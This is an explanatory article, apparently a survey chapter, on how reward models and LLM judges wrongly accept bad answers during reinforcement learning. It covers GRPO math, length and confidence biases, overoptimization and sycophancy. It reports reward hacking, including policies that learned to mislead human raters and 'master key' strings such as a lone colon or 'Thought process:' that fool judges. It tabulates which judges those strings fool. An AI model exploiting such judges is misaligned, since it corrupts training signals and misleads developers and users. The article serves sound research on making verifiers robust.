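# False positives in reward models and LLM judges: how training comes to reward wrong answers

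## How a judge's verdict becomes a training reward

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning. The model, called the policy, writes a response, something scores the response, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The score is called the reward. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this method to raise one model's accuracy on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9% (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*).

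For some tasks, a short program can compute the score used as the reward. For many others, a second language model supplies the score, and that model makes mistakes. One such mistake is a false positive, in which the model accepts a wrong answer. A policy trained on these verdicts can get better at producing answers that the model accepts while the answers stay the same in quality or get worse.

A verifier is anything that checks answers, whether a program with fixed rules or a learned model. A judge is a learned verifier whose verdict serves as the reward.

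### One training step

Suppose the policy is prompted with a mathematics problem that has a known answer, called the reference. The policy produces several answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. In the usual arrangement, described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the judge gets the question, the reference and one of the policy's answers, and outputs YES or NO. A YES becomes a reward of 1 and a NO a reward of 0. The training algorithm uses these rewards to change the policy's weights, then moves on to the next batch of problems.

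The DeepSeek run lasted 10,400 steps, each covering 32 questions with 16 answers apiece. A rule-based checker gave the verdicts in that run, more than five million in all, which is far too many for people to review.

The algorithm was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It converts each reward r into an advantage A by comparing it with the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt:

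A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

An answer's advantage is how far its reward is above or below the average for the answers sampled from the same prompt, divided by the spread of those rewards. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The same advantage applies to every word of the answer, so a decisive step in the argument and a stock opening phrase get equal credit. Two other terms in the formula limit how far a single update can move the policy and how far the policy can drift from a reference copy of the model.

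When rewards are 0 or 1 and the verifier accepts a share p of the group, each accepted answer has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each rejected one has −√(p/(1−p)). If it accepts 4 answers out of 16, those four get about +1.73 and the other twelve get −0.58. If it accepts only one, that answer gets +3.87, the largest value possible in a group of 16. If it accepts all of them or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Many developers therefore filter their problems in advance. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a common rule, which is to keep the problems that the starting model solves 20–80% of the time.

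The formula has no term for whether an answer is correct. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. If the policy cannot solve a problem, an error-free verifier scores all 16 answers 0, and no update follows. But if the verifier wrongly accepts one of those answers, that answer gets the full +3.87.

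### Where the reward comes from

To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people, or another model, which is better. Training then pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's by minimizing −log σ(r_preferred − r_other), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The trained model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. That score reflects correctness only to the extent that the people or model comparing the answers accounted for it. It also has no built-in threshold between right and wrong, so a false positive from a reward model means a wrong answer that scores above a correct one, or above whatever cut-off the developer has set.

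An LLM judge is a language model given written instructions for judging, though some developers also fine-tune it for the job. Lambert reprints the instructions from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation, which tell the judge to pick the better of two answers and disregard their order, their length and the assistants' names. This judge has no reference answer, so on a hard problem, telling whether an answer is right may be about as difficult as solving the problem. A judge that is given a reference answer only has to decide whether the two answers are equivalent, which should be much easier.

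A rule-based checker uses no learned model. It either takes the final answer from an agreed place, such as a box at the end of the solution, and compares it with the reference, or runs a program against a set of tests. Training on these checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), although the term now also covers training where an LLM judge compares the answers.

Projects often combine several ways of checking answers. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes one that uses exact text matching for some factual questions, the Math-Verify library for mathematics, test cases for code, and an LLM judge for trivia, science and medical questions. The judge, a small open model called Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, but not the policy's reasoning.

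Training uses judges despite their errors, mostly because rules can't grade every kind of answer. A rule can confirm that 809 equals 809, but when the answer is a function, an interval or an algebraic expression with a dozen equivalent forms, it tends to reject correct answers in forms its author did not foresee. For an essay, a rule has nothing to match against. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training on rule-based and model-based verifiers and found that a strong model-based verifier mattered most where answers were hard to verify. Human comparisons are also expensive, and Zhao and colleagues note that LLM judges often agree with people more than 80% of the time.

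At DeepSeek, Guo and colleagues used no learned reward models for mathematics, code or logic, because they had seen policies exploit such models in large training runs. They still used reward models for general requests, including writing, because they had no dependable rule to use instead.

### What counts as a false positive

In the simplest false positive, the judge accepts a wrong answer. For example, the reference answer is 12, the policy produces reasoning that ends in 15, and the judge outputs YES.

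Zhao and colleagues found that LLM judges sometimes accept a response with no answer in it, such as a lone colon or the words "Thought process:", as a correct solution. This is a false positive by any definition, and it matters for training because the policy can give the same response to any problem without any mathematical ability, whereas a wrong argument for 15 fits only one problem.

The remaining case is a correct final answer that rests on invalid reasoning. As Gupta and Joshi point out, accepting such an answer is a false positive if the developer intended to reward valid reasoning, but not if the intended reward was for a correct final answer. Better answer matching can't prevent these false positives, because the answer does match.

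*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small Qwen model trained on final answers alone. The problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers satisfying a certain equation. After trying two pairs that failed, the model wrote down the right pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It checked the pair only for n = 1, then declared it the only solution after an argument that contained a miscalculation. A checker that compares final answers gives this solution full reward.

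Four annotators sorted that model's unsound solutions into six types. The most common, with 34 instances, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. There were 21 of the "miracle steps" of the title, in which the correct expression appears without any derivation.

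To find out where miracle steps come from, the researchers made the model give a final answer with no working and looked at its 64 most likely candidates. For problems with a miracle step, the correct answer was among them 83% of the time, against 63% for the other types. They take this as a sign that the model memorized answers from its original training text. That seems plausible, but the experiment shows only that the model could produce the answer without the reasoning. In either case, a reward for the final answer reinforces the shortcut as strongly as it reinforces a proof.

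Larger models less often reach the right answer by unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues assembled 32 problems that the small model had solved only by unsound reasoning, and counted 4 unsound solutions out of 29 for GPT-5 and 12 out of 25 for o4-mini, both OpenAI models from 2025. Because the researchers chose problems that tend to produce unsound solutions, these rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that drawing more samples does not help, since more attempts also give a model more chances to reach the right answer by unsound reasoning.

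Both of these groups use "false positive" for correct answers with bad reasoning, while papers on LLM judges mostly use it for wrong or empty answers, so the rates they report are not comparable.

### How many rewards are undeserved

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Because training acts on accepted answers, precision describes the training signal more closely than either error rate does. Precision depends on both error rates and on how often the policy answers correctly.

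Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and it reads 1,000 answers.

| Correct answers among the 1,000 | Correct answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | Share of rewards undeserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 200 (20%) | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| 50 (5%) | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 10 (1%) | 9 | 99 | 92% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but its precision falls from 69% when the policy gets 20% of answers right to 32% when the policy gets 5% right. At 32%, most of the answers that training reinforces are wrong. The same judge therefore does the most damage on hard problems, where developers most want the policy to improve.

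GRPO makes this effect more pronounced because it samples a group of answers to each problem. If the policy never solves a problem and the judge has an FPR of 10% with independent errors, the chance that the judge accepts at least one of 16 sampled answers is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. So a problem that should have produced no update produces one about four times out of five, always in favour of a wrong answer. Whether those updates cancel out or accumulate over a long run depends on whether the accepted answers have something in common.

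Filtering problems by difficulty helps less if the same judge is used to estimate the difficulty. If the judge has a false positive rate of 25%, a problem that the policy never solves would appear to have a solve rate of about 25%, and a filter that keeps problems with solve rates between 20% and 80% would keep it.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and reward hacking

The proxy reward drives the updates. It stands in for what the developer wants, which is usually too expensive or too vague to measure millions of times. A gold reward is a more trusted measure, such as human grading or a much stronger judge, that developers use only to check how training is going. If both rewards rise, the policy is probably improving. If the proxy keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls, the policy has found ways to raise its score that have little to do with the task. Lambert distinguishes this from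 ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on the examples it has seen and badly on new ones. Here the policy may get high proxy rewards on new examples too, but the proxy is the wrong thing to measure.

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The term describes the policy's behaviour, whereas a false positive is an error in a single verdict. A policy may never learn to exploit a judge's frequent false positives, but it can come to rely entirely on a rare kind.

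An early experiment shows the gap between the two rewards. As Lambert recounts it, Bai and colleagues in 2022 split a set of preference data in half, built one reward model from each half, and trained a policy against the first. By about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model had stopped carrying over to the second. The second model was "gold" only in a loose sense, because it had learned from the same kind of data and probably shared many of the first one's errors. The real shortfall may therefore have been larger than the measured one.

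The final stage of training DeepSeek-R1 ran for 1,700 steps. Guo and colleagues used the preference-based reward only in the last 400, because they had found that more steps with it could lead to reward hacking.

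## Why reward models come to prefer length, format and confidence

A reward model picks up its preference for long answers, bulleted lists and a confident tone while learning from comparisons between answers. Nobody programs these preferences in, and they can arise even if the people comparing the answers never make a mistake.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer to a prompt has a score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

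P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns a gap of 0 into a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 into 73% and a gap of 3 into 95%. Fitting this formula to people's choices, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues set out in *RewardBench 2* (2025), gives the loss introduced earlier:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the chosen answer is already 3 points ahead, the loss is about 0.05 and the pair barely changes the model. If it is 3 points behind, the loss is about 3.05 and the pair has a large effect. Each pair pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice.

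The reward model gets the same update whether a person chose an answer because it was correct, because it was easier to read or because it sounded confident.

### An example with two features

Suppose that every training pair has one correct and one wrong answer, and that people always choose the correct one. The reward model can't tell for certain which is which, but it has two features to go on. One is a rough check, such as whether the numbers in the working agree with each other. In 80% of pairs, the correct answer passes this check and the wrong one fails. In the other 20% it is the other way round. The second feature is length. One answer in each pair is 100 words longer, and in 70% of pairs the longer one is correct, perhaps because a policy that can solve a problem has more working to show. Assume that the two features go wrong independently. The score is

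r = a × (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) + b × (length in hundreds of words)

Both weights start at zero, so the model gives every choice a probability of 50%. Out of 100 pairs, 70 push b up and 30 push it down, each with equal force, so b rises. As it rises, the model predicts the 70 pairs better and the 30 worse, so the 70 push less and the 30 push harder. The two sides balance at b = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. By the same reasoning, a settles at ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Length keeps its weight because using it as well as the check lowers the average loss from 0.50 to 0.45.

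Every extra hundred words now adds 0.85 points to an answer's score, whatever their content. This does little harm on pairs like those in the training data, because the check outweighs length whenever the two conflict. But the policy can write answers that differ in length by more than 100 words. A wrong answer that fails the check scores 0.31 points higher than a correct one if it is 200 words longer. If it is 500 words longer, it scores 2.85 points higher, and the reward model assigns a probability of about 95% to a person preferring it. The training data contains no counterexamples, because no pair differed that much in length.

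The longer answers in the data were more often correct because working through a problem takes more words. Adding words to a wrong answer raises its score without making it correct.

Lists, confident phrasing and agreement with the user can earn points in the same way. The reward model gives weight to a feature if it helps predict people's choices beyond what the model's other features already predict. If the check in the example were perfect, length would not improve the prediction, and its weight would be zero. So these biases should be worst on questions where the reward model is least able to judge whether an answer is right.

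Real labellers also make mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or wordy. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model against a reward model that learned from human preferences.) A reward model that learns from such choices will favour these features too, and predicting the choices more accurately would only make it reproduce the labellers' mistakes more closely.

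### The rise and fall of the gold reward

The example implies that optimizing against a reward model should help at first and then do harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

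They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy's weights stay fixed, but it generates n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. For both methods, they tracked how far the output had moved from the original policy's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero at the start and grows as the answers become less likely under the original policy.

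As optimization went on, the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward fitted these formulas:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast the gold reward improves at first, and β how strongly it later declines. Both depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, beyond which the optimized answers would be worse than the original ones. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

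Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline was weaker. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one's. Penalizing movement away from the original policy, as many training runs do, had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

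Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimization moves answers outside the range on which the proxy was accurate. For example, in other experiments they had seen optimized policies write very long answers to questions that called for short ones. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise of the same variance, with both normally distributed, the gold score would rise half as fast as the proxy score, but it would not fall.

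*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve in methods that skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. The reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods as well, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length can't have been the only feature involved.

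Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in gold reward can't exceed

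s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The K term is there because a policy that stays close to its starting point can shift only so much probability towards better answers. The M term is there because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and say nothing about the rest, so the policy can't do better than the best of those 2M. Optimizing well past K = log(pM) risks following differences in score that the data never supported.

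Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold reward followed √log M almost exactly (R² = 0.992), while a straight line in M fitted poorly (0.571). Plain log M did nearly as well (0.990), so the experiment supports slow growth more strongly than it supports this particular formula. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √log M by only 1.4. The experiment selected or reweighted answers that a fixed policy had already written and did not train a policy, so reinforcement learning might behave differently.

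### What recent reward models favour

Early work mostly found that reward models preferred longer answers. In a 2023 study, Singhal and colleagues trained a policy against a reward model that had learned from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The policy's answers became longer and worse, according to a summary of the study by Wen and colleagues.

By 2026 the preference for length had partly reversed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models at or near the top of a public ranking, and an older one called DeBERTa. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, it paired a wrong answer with a correct one. These averaged 184 and 171 words, and a language model then lengthened the correct answers to an average of 477. Only DeBERTa showed the classic bias toward length. It chose between the original answers no better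 than chance, but picked the correct answer much more often once that answer was long. Several of the recent models did worse when the correct answer was long, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above it. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

The bias is also fairly weak in ordinary use. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same open-ended prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a much smaller demonstration, in which a reward model scored the bare answer "Rome" above longer correct answers to a question about Italy's capital.

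Reward models still prefer confident answers. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, the five models' accuracy at picking them over wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average. All five also preferred wrong answers without the hedge to wrong answers with it. A policy trained on such scores would score higher by stating its guesses as facts.

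The test for agreement with the user started with questions that each reward model got right when the user offered no opinion. It then added a suggested answer to the user's message and counted how often the reward model favored that answer.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
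| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

Even the best model sided with the user's mistake on about a quarter of the questions it had otherwise got right. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy also varied by 2% to 28% with the position of the correct option. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length, hedging and position by editing the model's internal activations. This did not work for agreement with the user, because removing the harmful agreement also removed some of the useful kind.

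Verbosity still appears in training with other kinds of judge. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to predict what a person would say next in a conversation. An LLM judge compared each prediction with the person's real reply and scored it for similar meaning and completeness. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the share of comparisons in which human annotators preferred the model's reply to the real one fell from 36.5% to zero. The model's replies had become long and over-accommodating, full of affirmations and side details. The completeness criterion probably encouraged this, since a longer reply is more likely to include what the real one contained.

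### How often a better-presented wrong answer wins

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures this preference directly. In one example, a correct description of Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made it wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a vague closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised the wrong version to 4.66, above the correct one.

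The benchmark covers 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a good and a bad answer, and each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. This gives nine pairings of a good answer with a bad one per prompt. In the "easy" pairings the good answer is more elaborate, in the "normal" ones the styles match, and in the "hard" ones the bad answer is more elaborate. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward model that scores content should do well on all three, while one that relies on length or Markdown does well on the easy pairings and poorly on the hard ones.

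On the hard pairings, where the bad answer is better presented, a leading reward model of 2024 was right 46.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. Newer models may do much better, given how much the length bias has changed, but RM-Bench is not yet solved. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) lists five open reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that write out an assessment before scoring. They get between 59% and 68% on RM-Bench's chat questions, where guessing gets 50%.

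RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues, measures how often a wrong answer scores highest for any reason, but it does not vary style separately. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model scores one correct answer and three wrong ones, and passes if the correct answer gets the highest score. Guessing would pass 25% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest average in the paper's table, at 84.1%. It gets 77.6% on mathematics, so a wrong answer scores highest on more than a fifth of those problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, gets 89.8% on the same problems, although its overall average is lower.

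Some apparent errors come from the benchmark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags RewardBench 2 items with wrong or debatable labels. In one, the response labeled correct refuses to write a *Game of Thrones* script, citing copyright, and a harmless piece of fan fiction is labeled wrong.

A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee a good training run. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. Malik and colleagues found that results can drop sharply when the reward model and the policy come from different model families, whatever the reward model's score. A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of answers, but training keeps producing new answers and reinforces those the reward model overrates.

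### When people judge the trained policy

Wen and colleagues asked whether a policy that learns to satisfy a flawed reward also gets better at convincing people. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the reading task, the policy answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its choice. The reward came either from a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments or from a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots. The programming task used tests instead of a reward model. A program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two easiest tests, a rule meant to imitate people's habit of trying a few simple cases.

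The researchers then hired 35 people to judge answers in the reading task and 10 students to judge programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. They paid more for correct verdicts and did not tell the judges whether an answer came from before or after training. Training barely changed correctness, but the judges approved the trained models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The table gives the human false positive rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

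| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed all three to five of the tests a judge wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

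In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and dispute that its training setup was standard. In the reading task, the code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the stories. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could respond only to how the argument sounded.

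Chandna and colleagues re-ran the reading task with the general reward model. They used a newer policy model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they limited the information again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the hacking did not return. The original result therefore also depended on the choice of model or prompt. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues regard the limited information as a deliberate part of the design, because real evaluators often can't check everything either.

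The re-run covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the prompts cut short, and its result remains untested. The reading results do support a narrower claim, which matches the two-feature example. A reward model that isn't given the story can't check whether an answer is correct, so the policy can raise its score only by making a better-sounding argument.

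## How often LLM judges accept wrong answers when they have the reference

Most LLM judges that have the reference answer accept few ordinary wrong answers. But some of them accept most responses that contain no answer, and changing the judge's instructions can lower the acceptance rate for these responses from nearly 90% to zero.

### Responses with no answer in them

Zhao and colleagues came across the problem when a training run collapsed and the policy's answers shrank to stock openings that the judge kept rewarding. They then drew up a list of ten such responses, which they call master keys:

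- a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon
- "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution"
- the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words for "solution"

They submitted each key as the entire response to every problem in five datasets. Three were mathematical: GSM8K (1,319 grade-school word problems), MATH (5,000 high-school competition problems) and 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. The other two, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning, together had 11,000 general questions. The judge always had the question and the reference answer, and every YES was a false positive.

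General-purpose judges had fairly strict instructions. They had to compare only the final answers, reply YES or NO without explanation, and choose NO if the solution was "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous". Judges fine-tuned for the job used their own default instructions.

| Judge | Average FPR over all keys and datasets | Highest FPR for one key on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
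| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge (fine-tuned) | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (fine-tuned) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (fine-tuned) | 1.1% | 11.5% |

For training, the second column matters more, because a policy can exploit a judge with a single response that works. General-Verifier rejected most of the keys almost every time but accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of AIME problems. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space on 58% of MATH problems but on none of the Multi-subject questions. A developer who tried a few keys on one dataset could easily and wrongly conclude that either judge was safe.

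Phrases other than the ten keys also work. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short texts for wording close to the English keys and tried a few matches on GPT-4o. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." for 50% of problems and "Solution:" for 37%, but "The solution" for only 8%. Blocking a fixed list of phrases would therefore miss many others that work.

### Ordinary wrong answers

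Most of the wrong answers a policy writes are real attempts that end in the wrong number, and judges reject these much more reliably. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested six judges on 1,000 answers from a small policy, half correct and half wrong. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Qwen2.5-7B scored 98.7%, so its FPR was at most 2.6%, even if all its errors were false positives. The same calculation gives at most 6.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics.

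Under the same instructions, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems. On 90% of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted a bare claim that the answer was correct and could be proved. Accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore almost useless for predicting these failures. Zhao and colleagues' results show the same gap for Llama 3 70B, which gave the right verdict on 92.5% of the answers in VerifyBench, a test of judges with human-checked labels, but accepted the master keys about 81% of the time.

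A second study supports the low figure for Qwen2.5-7B. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave judges the answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted. GPT-4o, which agreed closely with two human annotators, judged roughly a sixth of these answers correct. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 51% of the correct answers, and 84% of the answers it accepted were correct. Together these figures imply an FPR of about 2%.

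Some judges do worse. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Cai and colleagues in which an LLM verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. If a policy got 5% of its answers right, about 88% of the rewards would go to wrong answers, even if the policy never learned to exploit the verifier.

Reward models work without the reference. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, tested two of them on about 1,500 GSM8K examples, after altering numbers in half of the examples to make them wrong. They used a cut-off to convert each model's score into a yes or no.

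| Reward model | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Share of rewards undeserved if the policy is right 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 38% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | 86% |

AceMath-7B-RM has a low FPR, but it rejects two in five correct answers. A stricter cut-off on any reward model likewise reduces false positives but rejects more correct answers. The FPR could be higher in training, because the wrong answers in this test were artificial. Altering a number often leaves the working inconsistent, whereas a policy's own mistake may run consistently through the whole solution.

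### Why two studies disagree about Qwen2.5-72B

Huang and colleagues also tested responses meant to fool the judge, but their judges accepted them much less often than Zhao and colleagues' did. They used 471 problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems for training, and 13 types of response, including single symbols, 1,000 random characters, the word "True", claims that the answer had been checked, and fake system messages. For each problem they picked one response of each type at random, giving 6,123 tests per judge.

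| Judge | Question in the prompt | Reasons before the verdict | Average FPR | Highest FPR for one type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | Yes | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | Yes | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No | Yes | 22.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | No | Yes | 12.0% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No | Yes | 12.3% | 25.5% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B (fine-tuned) | Yes | Yes | 18.8% | 35.0% |
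| General-Verifier (fine-tuned) | Yes | Yes | 7.7% | 28.5% |
| xVerify-0.5B (fine-tuned) | Yes | No | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| xVerify-3B (fine-tuned) | Yes | No | 0.4% | 1.1% |

Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of these responses but 66.8% of the master keys. The gap has little to do with which responses each study used, because both included punctuation. Huang and colleagues found that the model accepted single symbols 0.4% of the time, while Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a full stop on 79% of MATH problems and a colon on 87%.

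The difference in prompts probably matters more. Zhao and colleagues included the question, while Huang and colleagues left it out for general-purpose models to keep the judge from overthinking a simple comparison. They describe doing this for models of up to 7 billion parameters and appear to have done the same for larger ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested this difference by deleting the question from their own prompt and leaving the rest almost unchanged. The table gives the average FPR over the ten keys.

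| Dataset | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

On mathematics, removing the question lowers Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate to about the level that Huang and colleagues measured. Whether the judge sees the question is therefore the best-supported explanation for the disagreement, though the two studies also differed in their problems and in whether the judge wrote out its reasoning. Huang and colleagues told the judge to reject nonsense such as random strings, but Zhao and colleagues' judge accepted the keys despite a similar warning.

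Zhao and colleagues recommend removing the question only for mathematics, because a judge often can't tell whether two free-form answers are equivalent without seeing the question. Removing it also did little to protect the larger judge on NaturalReasoning, where reference answers are often long.

The difference in prompts also makes one of Huang and colleagues' own comparisons hard to interpret. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 20,000 examples of judging to make R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, and the average FPR rose from 12.3% to 18.8%. They conclude that fine-tuning made the judge more fragile, but the fine-tuned version was also shown the question, and its instructions no longer mentioned nonsense. Either of these prompt changes might account for the increase. Lyu and colleagues found a bigger gap between the two judges, with acceptance of a lone "{" rising from 13% to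 63%, but they reused the same pair of prompts.

### Why the question might matter

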